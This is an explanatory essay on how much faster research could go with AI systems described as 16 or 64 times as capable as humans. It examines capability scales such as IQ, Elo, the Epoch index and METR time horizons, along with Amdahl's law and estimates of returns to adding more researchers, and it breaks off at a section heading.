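# How much more research an AI 16 or 64 times as capable as a human could do

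## What the question asks

Forecasters sometimes describe future artificial intelligence (AI) systems as 16 or 64 times as capable as a human researcher. Economists who study innovation want to know how such systems would affect the pace of science and technology. For example, a laboratory that develops cancer drugs might employ 50 researchers and expect its next drug to reach patients in eight years. If it replaced all 50 with AI systems that, according to their maker, are each 16 times as capable as the person they replace, a board member might ask how much sooner the drug would arrive.

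Some of the eight years are spent waiting for cells to grow, and a good deal more following patients through a trial. A more capable researcher couldn't shorten either wait. Dividing eight years by 16 gives six months, and dividing by 64 gives six and a half weeks, but both figures treat all eight years as thinking time. They also assume that "16 times as capable" has a definite meaning.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies about a question similar to the board member's. They were asked to imagine an AI company replacing each employee with 30 equally skilled digital copies that each thought 30 times as fast as a person, which would increase mental labour 900-fold. The researchers still expected a shortage of computing power for experiments to hold back progress.

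### From ability to progress

The board member's question treats four different quantities as one. Ability is how well the AI does a stated kind of mental work. Research effort is the amount of work that goes into research, measured in equivalent human researchers. Research output is the results, methods and working products of that effort, weighted by their value where anyone can judge it. The rate of progress is how fast the thing under study improves. For the laboratory, that might mean how many months of life each year of research adds for a cancer patient.

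The first step is to convert capability into research effort. If "16 times as capable" means that each system does all of a researcher's work 16 times as fast, then 50 systems supply the effort of 800 researchers. If the systems can read papers and design molecules but can't handle mice, the figure of 800 applies only to the desk work, and the laboratory still needs people for the animal work. If the maker took the 16 from a test score, we can't infer any definite amount of effort from it.

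The next step is to convert research effort into output. Eight hundred researchers in a building with equipment for 50 would queue for the same microscopes, and some would chase the same idea. Their output would also be harder to value than to count. According to the Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), nearly 1,000 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps on their own) wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks between August and November 2026. People then had to review the studies and decide which results deserved attention.

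Finally, how much progress a laboratory's output produces depends on the difficulty of the subject. If the easy improvements in cancer treatment came first, the laboratory needs more and more output to keep patients' survival rising at the old pace. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call this the fundamental tension in predicting how far AI will speed up science, because AI adds to research while each further advance may require more research than the last. The amount of research and the amount required for each advance can both grow exponentially. A small difference between the two growth rates then determines the long-run outcome, and that difference is hard to measure early on.

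So two people can agree on how able an AI is and still give the board very different dates. Much of the dispute is about the steps that come after an AI has the ability.

### Speed, number and quality

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that a greater-than-human intelligence could take. A speed superintelligence, as quoted in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing thinking system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, compares the three forms to a baker who bakes a cake faster, bakes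 more cakes or bakes better ones.

Each form has a matching multiple. The speed multiple is how many times faster than a human the AI does the same thinking. At a multiple of 16, a year of human thinking takes about 23 days, and at 64 it takes less than six. The number multiple is how many times as many researchers of equal ability work at once, so multiples of 16 and 64 would turn the laboratory's 50 researchers into 800 and 3,200. The quality multiple is how many times as much a better researcher achieves with the same time and resources. A laboratory with a quality multiple of 16 would produce 16 drugs of equal worth with the budget, equipment and eight years that used to yield one.

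Faster thinking and more copies can have different effects, even when they multiply to the same total. Four copies thinking at four times human speed and 16 copies thinking at human speed both come to 16. On a proof in which each line depends on the one before, the four fast copies could finish in a quarter of the time a person would take, while the 16 slower ones might finish hardly any sooner than one person. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. People in a group also have to spend time talking to each other.

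Bostrom's forms don't all match the multiples closely. A collective can improve through better organisation with no new members, which a number multiple doesn't measure. Quality is the worst match, because Bostrom had in mind tasks that humans can't do in practice, much as other animals can't do algebra. If no human would ever have found a result, no ratio can express how much better the AI did. A quality multiple therefore makes sense only for work that people could also have done with more time or money.

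Bostrom also thought any of the three forms could eventually develop the other two. That would make the differences between them less important in the long run, but the board member asked about the next eight years.

### Standard deviations, research taste and effective compute

Writers on the subject use three technical terms. One is the standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread in a population. Suppose the men in a country average 175 cm in height, with an SD of 7 cm. A man of 182 cm is then one SD above the average, and if heights follow a bell curve, about one man in six is taller than he is. Forecasters use SDs, or gaps between groups of people, to describe how far an AI is beyond the best human. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), for instance, defines a superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional,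 at virtually all mental tasks. Such a lead is a distance, which can't be converted into a multiple without further assumptions. In the height example, a man two SDs above the average is 1.08 times the average height.

Research taste is skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth the resources. Skill at carrying out research can't make up for a bad choice. *TastyBench*, a project to measure taste in AI models, distinguishes strategic taste, which is skill at choosing problems, from tactical taste, which is skill at designing experiments and interpreting results. The cancer laboratory can run only so many trials, so taste is a large part of what a better mind could contribute there, because it makes each trial more valuable.

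Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. For example, an algorithm that reaches an old result with a third of the computation triples the effective compute of the machines that run it. To estimate how fast effective compute grows each year, Genewein and colleagues multiply three rates: about 1.5 times from cheaper hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms. The product is a little over 11, which they round down to 10. Effective compute is an input, though, and they leave open whether ability would grow in proportion to it or far more slowly. An AI with 16 times the effective compute of its predecessor could therefore be much less than 16 times as able.

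### The two poles

The view at one extreme is that superhuman ability would multiply the rate of discovery many times over. Some of the best evidence for it comes from biology. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, notes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that biologists had known of CRISPR, a part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Somebody could have had the idea much earlier. A tiny number of researchers make most such discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or access to equipment. *Superintelligence is already here, today*, an essay by the economist Noah Smith in Noahpinion, emphasises breadth. A human scientist can master one or two complex subjects, whereas an AI can be an expert in all of them at once, and so could connect results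 that specialists in separate fields never compare.

At the other extreme, other limits absorb most of the gain. Experiments take time, instruments and money are scarce, and a project can go no faster than the parts AI can't speed up. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) gives the example of regression analysis, a statistical method economists rely on that involves inverting large tables of numbers. He estimates that one such inversion would take him a lifetime by hand, while his computer does it in a minute. Computers have made this important research task tens of millions of times faster, but economists' understanding of the economy has not sped up nearly as much.

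Amodei thinks both extremes are false. He borrows from economics the idea that the value of an extra unit of something depends on what else is available. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He therefore thinks people should ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much, and over what period, a bit more intelligence helps with a given task when everything else stays the same. He lists the speed of the physical world and the lack of good data among the things that limit intelligence.

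Jones took up the phrase and built a model to quantify it. The model can produce both extremes. Suppose that a third of research spending goes on machines and the rest on people, and that weak spots hold a project back about as strongly as Jones believes they do in a typical field. If the machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress would at first be 2.25 times as fast. If infinitely good machines also took over 90% of the tasks that people now do, it could be as much as 225 times as fast. Because ability is infinite in both cases, the hundredfold difference comes entirely from the share of the work that machines can do. Jones expects this share to be far higher in pure mathematics or software design than in drug development or particle physics.

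Amodei's guess for biology lies between those two figures. He expects AI to speed up major discoveries at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. This is bold by most standards, and his company sells AI. But the AI he has in mind, as Jones describes it, is millions of copies of a genius, each running at 10 to 100 times human speed. So even in this optimistic forecast, multiplying ability by millions speeds up progress only about tenfold.

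### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

AI systems already beat people at some research tasks. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report in *ScientistTwo* that their research agent improved on the best human result in 86 of 107 AI research problems. With less guidance, the systems do worse. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to invent a training method as good as one people had recently devised, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two research proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for random guessing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that its agents, working unaided, succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take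 a person two to four hours, and describes humans as "still central". For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the researchers in charge of the main training phase credited every core idea to people, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Two months later, for GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described ideas they had worked out in conversation with the company's coding agent.

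None of these results shows that AI is 2, 16 or any other number of times as capable as a human researcher, and there is no accepted scale for measuring this. *Superintelligence 5* remarks that it isn't obvious how to multiply the quality of thinking by a factor, and Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum without setting exact thresholds. The figures 16 and 64 are best treated as test values, which mean something only once we specify what the AI does 16 times as much of, or 16 times as fast. Sixteen is four doublings and 64 is two more, so making the same estimate for both shows whether the later doublings in ability increase research as much as the earlier ones did.

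## What "16 times as intelligent" could measure

A claim that one thing is 16 times another needs a scale with a true zero, as temperature shows. Someone who dips a hand into three bowls of water can rank them from coldest to hottest. That ranking is an ordinal scale, which gives the order but not the size of the gaps. A Celsius thermometer gives an interval scale, on which the rise from 10°C to 20°C equals the rise from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. The ratio changes because people chose where to put zero on both scales. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because its zero is the lowest possible temperature. In kelvins the two temperatures are about 293 and 283, so 20°C is about 3.5% hotter than 10°C.

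Multiplying 10°C by 16 gives 160°C, but converting it to kelvins before multiplying gives about 4,250°C. If the maker of the cancer laboratory's AI systems calls them 16 times as intelligent as a researcher, the board should first ask what kind of scale the number comes from.

### IQ and benchmark scores

IQ is a rank converted into a number. Test designers rank people by their raw scores, then fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, both chosen by convention. Gregory Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the EA Forum, that somebody with an IQ of 150 isn't 50% smarter than average. If the designers had set the average at zero, taking ratios of scores would make everybody above it infinitely many times as smart as the average person.

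Sixteen times the average IQ would be 1,600, or 100 standard deviations above the mean. On a perfect bell curve, the highest scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195, so 1,600 doesn't correspond to any rank among humans. Forecasters who count standard deviations beyond the best human also have to extend the scale past the human range. IQ tests may also measure something different in a machine. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) points out that language models already score above the human average on them. High scores may go together with a wider set of abilities in people, but we can't assume that they do in an AI.

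AI developers rely more on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A benchmark score has a true zero, so 20% is twice 10%, but getting no questions right doesn't mean having no ability. Scores also can't go above 100%, so if a human researcher scores more than 6.25%, no AI can score 16 times as much. For an AI to score 64 times as much, the human can't score more than about 1.56%.

How much a model's score rises depends on which questions the benchmark's designers included. Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A model that gains 20 percentage points has solved 60 more problems, but the score alone doesn't show whether it became much better at mathematics or learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems.

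### Elo ratings

Chess players use Elo ratings, which turn the results of games into numbers. Only the gap between two ratings matters. The stronger player's expected score per game, with a win worth one point and a draw half a point, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The ratings have no true zero, so a player rated 2,800 isn't twice as good as one rated 1,400. But the gap between two ratings implies odds, which are a ratio. If the stronger player takes 16 points for every one the weaker player takes, the odds are 16 to 1, the stronger player's expected score is 16/17, or 94.1%, and the rating gap is 400 × log₁₀(16), or about 482 points. Odds of 64 to 1 correspond to a gap of about 722 points and an expected score of 98.5%, only about 4 percentage points higher.

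Researchers could rate scientific work in the same way. Suppose a panel compares 17 pairs of research plans, each with one by the AI and one by a person, and prefers the AI's plan in 16 of them. The AI is then 16 times as likely as the person to win a comparison, but its plans may be only slightly better. Lewis illustrates this with two job applicants, Alice and Bob, of whom Alice is 10% more productive. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will almost always hire Alice, while one who can detect only differences of 50% will hire Bob nearly as often. Alice's odds of being hired therefore depend on how well the employer can judge productivity.

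The best chess programs would never lose to a human, so their ratio of wins to losses would be infinite, but few people would call them infinitely better at chess.

The same calculation works on an exam if we treat each question as an opponent. A pupil who gets six questions out of ten right has odds of 6 to 4, and one who gets four right has odds of 4 to 6. The first pupil is 1.5 times as good by marks and 2.25 times as good by odds.

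### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of 41 benchmarks into a single number for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

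C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is how steeply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. If α is 1, it scores 27% when its capability is one unit below the difficulty and 88% when its capability is two units above. A computer then looks for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the real scores.

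The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues say that this is untrue and that they assumed it for simplicity. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming benchmark than the formula predicted. On GeoBench, which tests more than text, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

The formula also assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, which may only be shifted or stretched. The curve's shape determines how much capability a rise in score represents. On the S-shaped curve, going from 27% to 88% takes three times as much extra capability as going from 27% to 50%, compared with about 2.7 times as much on a straight line. Lewis reports that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at the top and bottom, and that it fitted the data about as well. Changing the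 curve in such ways makes little difference to the broad trend, but it does change the sizes of particular gaps.

The scale's zero and unit have no natural meaning, so the index is at best like the Celsius scale. Adding 100 to every C and D leaves every predicted score the same, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy benchmark. For the published index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it describes absolute values as "meaningless by themselves".

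A scale that measures AI ability as a multiple of human ability would also have to include humans. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds several tiers of human performance, but calls putting people and AI models on one axis "arguably quite objectionable". Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI.

### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their ability in human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve to the AI's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts the AI has a 50% chance of success.

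Time horizons are measured in minutes, which have a true zero, so one horizon can be 16 times as long as another. An AI with a horizon of one hour would need four doublings to reach 16 hours and six to reach 64. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it couldn't confirm the 64-fold gain.

However, the horizon measures how hard a task the AI can do, not how much work it does. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like repairing a complicated program in which each repair exposes another fault. An AI whose horizon rises from one hour to 16 can attempt harder repairs, but it may complete no more one-hour jobs than before.

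The measure also depends on which humans set the baseline. METR's professionals have about five years' experience on average, but they start each task knowing little about the project. Lewis notes that on tasks taken from METR's own code, METR's staff were about ten times as fast as these outsiders. A task that takes a newcomer 16 hours might therefore take an insider about an hour and a half.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5 on both scales

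OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. The table compares them using two versions of METR's tasks, both reported in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and two versions of Epoch AI's scale. The published index values come from Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 divided by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon, January 2026 tasks | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 61 |
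| METR time horizon, earlier tasks | 5.4 minutes | 138 minutes | 26 |
| Capability score in Ho and colleagues | 1.60 | 2.65 | 1.66 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 | 150 | 1.19 |

So GPT-5 is 61 times as capable as GPT-4, or 19% more capable, depending on the scale. Epoch's two figures, 66% and 19%, differ almost entirely because of where Epoch put the zero. METR's two figures differ mainly because it changed the tasks. Its January figures are also uncertain, with ranges of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5. Combining the ends of those ranges gives ratios from 17 to 300. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so its later estimates differ somewhat.

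The two organisations' results for the models are compatible. Adding a fixed number of points on Epoch's index corresponds to multiplying METR's horizon by a fixed factor, as one reader pointed out in reply to Lewis's essay. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's horizon. The 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then correspond to almost five doublings, or about a 29-fold rise in the horizon. A formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to METR's earlier data gives a rise of about 48-fold.

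If each doubling of time horizon still corresponded to five more points on Epoch's index, an AI with 16 times GPT-5's time horizon would score 170, 13% more than GPT-5. One with 64 times the horizon would score 180, 20% more. Depending on the measure, the second system would be 64 times or 1.2 times as capable as GPT-5.

### The argument that there is no good y-axis

Lewis, who wrote his essay as a contractor for Forethought, argues that AI capability has no good y-axis, meaning that no existing scale has units that each stand for the same increase in ability. A test measures ability only if its score captures what the test is about, and what the test is about matches what we care about. Both conditions hold for sprinting, where somebody who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. The second condition fails for football. We can time how fast a footballer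 runs, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football.

Lewis thinks that the time horizon fails at the second step too. He gives a horizon of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the horizon, Opus 4.6 would have added more ability than all previous AI progress combined. He finds this implausible. He suggests instead that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so a steady improvement in ability would appear as an exponential rise in the time horizon.

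If Lewis is right and we know only the order of the models, we can still say that one model is better than another, or when an AI first outscored a particular group of people on a particular test. But we can't say that one model is 16 times as good as another. Suppose that model C is better than B, and B is better than A. Scores of 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C fit this order, and so do 1, 2 and 300. C beats A on both sets of scores, but its score is three times A's in the first set and 300 times A's in the second.

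Claims about acceleration aren't justified either, because four models scored 1, 2, 3 and 4 could equally be scored 1, 2, 4 and 8. Both Epoch's index and METR's horizon appear to rise faster from 2024. Lewis suspects that new tests explain part of this, because developers released models trained to reason step by step around the time that designers made more benchmarks for such reasoning. He admits his evidence is far from conclusive.

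Lewis can't quite rely on rank order alone, though, because his objection about Opus 4.6 assumes that we can tell a large gap from a small one. He accepts that we often can. For example, most people would agree that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that no single number measures the intelligence of both humans and chimpanzees, but that the gap between them is obvious. So it could make sense to call an AI far more capable than any human even if nobody could say how many times more.

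Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that even the ranking holds in general. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Any overall score depends on how much weight each goal and environment gets, and equally reasonable weights would give very different scores. This is a serious problem for AI, which can be superhuman at one task and poor at the next. (The AI researcher François Chollet goes further and denies that intelligence is a quantity that can grow without limit.) We can still rank systems on a specific kind of work, such as designing molecules.

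In practice, Lewis's argument rules out "16 times as intelligent" as a measurement, but not multiples of things that people can count directly. For example, GPT-5 could do tasks many times as long as those GPT-4 could do. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad, because people care about money and jobs for their own sake. Similarly, the board member wants a drug sooner and doesn't need to know how intelligent the AI is.

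### Time, cost and equivalent researchers

The simplest ratio is the speed multiple, measured by timing people and the AI on the same task. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps. This comparison leaves out the tasks they fail. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) also notes that many software developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, which makes time per task harder to measure.

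Averaging speeds across different tasks can be misleading. Suppose a project takes a researcher three months: one to read the literature, one to write software and one to interpret the results. An AI reads 64 times as fast, writes software 16 times as fast and takes four times as long to interpret the results. Its average speed is about 27 times the researcher's, but it finishes the project about a month later than the researcher would.

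The second ratio compares what a human and an AI cost to produce the same result. If an analysis costs $16,000 in salary and an AI can attempt it for $1,000, the AI appears to cost one-sixteenth as much. But if it succeeds only half the time and each attempt costs $2,000 to check, a successful analysis costs $6,000 on average, and the multiple falls to 2.7. The multiple also depends on prices that have nothing to do with ability. Without any checking or failures, a 75% fall in the price of computing would raise it from 16 to 64 with no change in the AI. A cheaper result also may not arrive any sooner.

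The third ratio comes closest to what the board member has in mind. It is the number of average researchers who would match the output of one AI, given the same equipment and time. Anyone using it has to specify who counts as average, since the ratio would be different for new graduates than for the laboratory's own senior staff. They also have to decide how to judge whether two sets of results are equally valuable.

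Even then, an AI that can replace 16 researchers may not do 16 times the work of one, because teams lose time to duplicated work and meetings. If 16 researchers together produce only eight times as much as one, an AI that matches them has a quality multiple of 8. An AI with a quality multiple of 16 would replace more than 16 of them. A maker who says "16 times" could mean the number of researchers replaced or the quality multiple, and the difference could be large.

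Such a number also doesn't exist for results that average researchers would never reach. Lewis asks how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915. If the answer is never, Einstein's multiple for that discovery is undefined. At routine calculation he might have been worth only one or two average physicists, so no average of the two figures would describe him well.

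## Thinking faster and working in greater numbers

Suppose the cancer laboratory spends half of its eight years thinking, which includes reading, planning and analysing results, and the other half waiting for cells, mice and patients. If its AI systems think 16 times as fast as people, the four years of thinking shrink to three months, and the drug arrives after four years and three months. If they think 64 times as fast, the thinking takes just over three weeks, but the drug arrives only about two months sooner than at 16 times.

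### Amdahl's law

This is an example of Amdahl's law. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can use them. For research, let p be the share of a project's time that people spend thinking, and let N be the speed multiple. Then

gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Here 1 − p is the time that stays the same, and p/N is what remains of the thinking.

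| Share of time spent thinking (p) | Gain at N = 16 | Gain at N = 64 | Gain if thinking took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 6.4 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 99% | 13.9 | 39.3 | 100 |

When thinking is half the project, thinking 16 times as fast already gives almost all the gain that speed can offer. Going from 16 to 64 makes a big difference only when the project involves hardly any waiting, and the gain is then very sensitive to p, the share of the project that is thinking. If p is 98% rather than 99%, thinking 64 times as fast speeds up the project 28 times instead of 39.

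Some thinking shouldn't count towards p because it doesn't delay the project. If a researcher writes up one experiment while the next one runs, writing faster wouldn't finish the project any sooner. The law also assumes the plan stays the same. A team that can do 16 months of thinking during a month-long experiment might realise it can skip the next experiment, or might think of three more to run.

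### Faster biomedical research

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) estimated how much faster each part of a project in biology or medicine could go. They divided a project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the results. Eight are mainly cognitive, and only carrying out the experiments is physical. They then searched for published comparisons of AI or automated laboratories with ordinary methods, and found 20 speed-ups in 16 publications.

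Most of the speed-ups were either below 3 times or very large, meaning more than 10 times for physical tasks and more than 50 times for cognitive ones. Hebenstreit and colleagues chose a speed-up of 2 times to represent current AI. For a far more capable future AI, they chose 100 times for cognitive work and 25 times for physical work. They call these higher figures conservative because some publications report larger speed-ups. But those larger speed-ups mostly come from narrow tasks under good conditions. For example, one AI system wrote an encyclopedia-style article in eight minutes, while human editors report needing 10 to 40 hours.

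Some of the physical speed-ups come from running more experiments at once rather than finishing each one sooner. One automated chemistry system carried out 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times the manual rate, but it handled 16 samples at a time, so a chemist waiting for one particular reaction wouldn't have got the result 40 times sooner.

Hebenstreit and colleagues extend Amdahl's reasoning to a whole project by adding biological time that nothing can shorten. Their example is a three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work, nine months of laboratory work that robots could speed up, and three months of fixed biological time. With their highest speedups, the project takes 24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months, a tenfold gain. The table adds the results of their formula for 16 and 64.

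| Speed of cognitive work | Laboratory work at today's speed | Laboratory work 25 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 36 months | 27.4 months |
| 16 times human | 13.5 months | 4.9 months |
| 64 times human | 12.4 months | 3.7 months |
| 100 times human | 12.2 months | 3.6 months |

Without robots, even a hundredfold increase in thinking speed makes the project only about three times as fast. The three months of fixed time are an assumption, and they make up most of the 3.6 months that remain. If six months were fixed instead, the highest figures would give a gain of 5.6 rather than 10. The calculation also covers only today's research methods, so it doesn't account for replacing some experiments with computer simulations.

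Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers to apply these figures to projects they had led. The projects had taken six years on average, with 73% of that time spent on cognitive tasks. Nearly all the researchers thought the highest figures were too optimistic for generating hypotheses and for designing and running experiments. They found large speed-ups more believable for ethics approval and for writing papers. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time. Eight people can't settle the question, especially as none of them had worked with an AI of this kind, but they knew how long the different parts of their own projects had taken.

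If all of that 73% were thinking, Amdahl's law would give gains of 3.2 times at a multiple of 16 and 3.6 times at 64. But some of the "cognitive" time is waiting. In one study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours per round. A reviewer who reads 64 times as fast would save less than six hours a round, and the journal would have to eliminate the queue to save the rest of the time.

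### More researchers on the same problem

Now suppose that the AI systems think no faster than people, but the laboratory has 800 of them instead of 50 researchers. They won't make 16 times as much progress, partly because some will duplicate each other's work. Imagine a field with 20 equally promising ideas, where each researcher independently picks one at random. On average, 16 researchers will try about 11 different ideas, while 64 will try only about 19.

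Researchers can avoid this by telling each other what they are doing, but that takes time too. A group of 50 people has 1,225 possible pairs, and a group of 800 has about 320,000. Managers reduce the number of conversations by dividing people into teams, but a team may then never hear about a result it needs from another team.

Economists call the combined loss the "stepping on toes" effect. They usually describe it with a parallel exponent, λ, so that

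gain = N^λ

where N is now the number multiple. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to double its progress.

| Parallel exponent (λ) | Gain from 16 times as many researchers | Gain from 64 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 7.0 | 18.4 |
| 1 | 16 | 64 |

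A single exponent is a simplification. In the example with 20 ideas, the exponent is about 0.87 when going from one researcher to 16, but about 0.39 when going from 16 to 64. Using an exponent that fits a small expansion could therefore greatly overestimate the gains from a large one.

### The evidence for the parallel exponent

Published estimates of λ are mostly low. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined earlier studies and found an average of about 0.2. At that value, 64 times as many researchers would little more than double the rate of progress. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research by labour, which is closer to what a number multiple means. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that published results differ systematically from unpublished ones. An appendix to *Economic impacts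 of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates that mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.5, though one range reaches 0.85.

Several of the listed studies use patents to measure research. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, warn that the number of patents can change because the law changes, even if researchers do nothing differently. Bad measurements of research can make λ look too low, because progress then appears to depend little on how much research people do.

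Erdil and colleagues tried to estimate λ themselves, using data on the US economy from 1948 to 2014. They assumed that technology improves according to a standard formula in growth economics:

growth rate of technology = c × I^λ / A^β

I is the amount of research, A is the level of technology, β is how quickly further improvement gets harder, and c is a constant. The best estimate of λ was 1.33, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the growth rate. But the standard error, a measure of how far chance could throw the estimate off, was 0.82, so values from 0.51 to 2.15 are within one standard error. Over that range, having 16 times as many researchers could multiply the growth rate by anything from 4 to almost 400.

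They couldn't even rule out that λ is zero, in which case extra researchers would add nothing. They conclude that the data don't particularly support the idea that more researchers drove US productivity growth.

The data can't determine λ because research and productivity both grew fairly steadily, research by about 5.15% a year and productivity by 1.41%. These rates are possible if extra researchers help a lot but new ideas quickly get harder to find, or if extra researchers help only a little and new ideas slowly get harder to find. In the formula, a λ of 1 with a β of about 3.7 fits the growth rates just as well as a λ of 0.3 with a β of 1.1. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the two series are so closely correlated that 67 years of data are worth only about three for telling λ and β apart. To estimate λ and β separately, economists would need to see research grow much faster or slower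 than usual while everything else stayed the same.

Studies of universities and countries give a more optimistic picture. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research* reviews eight studies of whether larger research systems produce more per unit of resources. Both studies that compared countries found increasing returns in most countries, meaning that doubling all the resources more than doubled the output. Among universities, some studies found increasing returns, some constant and some decreasing. However, in these studies equipment grows along with staff, while the board member is asking about more researchers in the same building. The studies also measure output in papers, citations and patents, so a discovery published by two teams counts as two papers even though it advances the science only once.

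Forecasters of AI progress often assume a higher exponent than the average that Sequeira and Neves found. For example, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses 0.6, which gives a roughly fivefold gain from 16 times as many researchers and a roughly 12-fold gain from 64 times as many. Any exponent between 0.2 and 0.7 is defensible, and the gain from 64 times as many researchers is eight times as large at 0.7 as at 0.2.

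### Copies of one researcher

These estimates all come from human researchers, and copies of a single AI might do better or worse. Identical copies have the same training, so they are likely to favour the same ideas. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) found that models repeated themselves more often as they produced more ideas, and used the repeats to estimate how many distinct ideas they could produce. That estimate is little guide to current systems because it is based on 2024 models, but repeats would become more common with any finite pool of ideas. Hebenstreit and colleagues similarly worry that a few dominant models could make research approaches more alike.

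On the other hand, copies may find it easier to coordinate. Forethought suggests they could share their internal states directly instead of describing them in words, and guesses that better coordination might be worth a factor of 3 to 10. Each new copy is also as good as the first, whereas a laboratory that expands from 50 people to 800 will probably have to accept weaker candidates. As Erdil and colleagues note, the last researcher hired may be less productive than average, so some of the loss that economists measure in human research may come from weaker recruits rather than duplicated work.

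In the field with 20 ideas, 16 copies that share a list of who is doing what would try 16 ideas instead of 11. But if their training leads them to take only five of the 20 seriously, they will try only those five, however well they coordinate. To get them to try more, the laboratory would have to give the copies different training or buy systems from several makers.

### Steps that must follow one another

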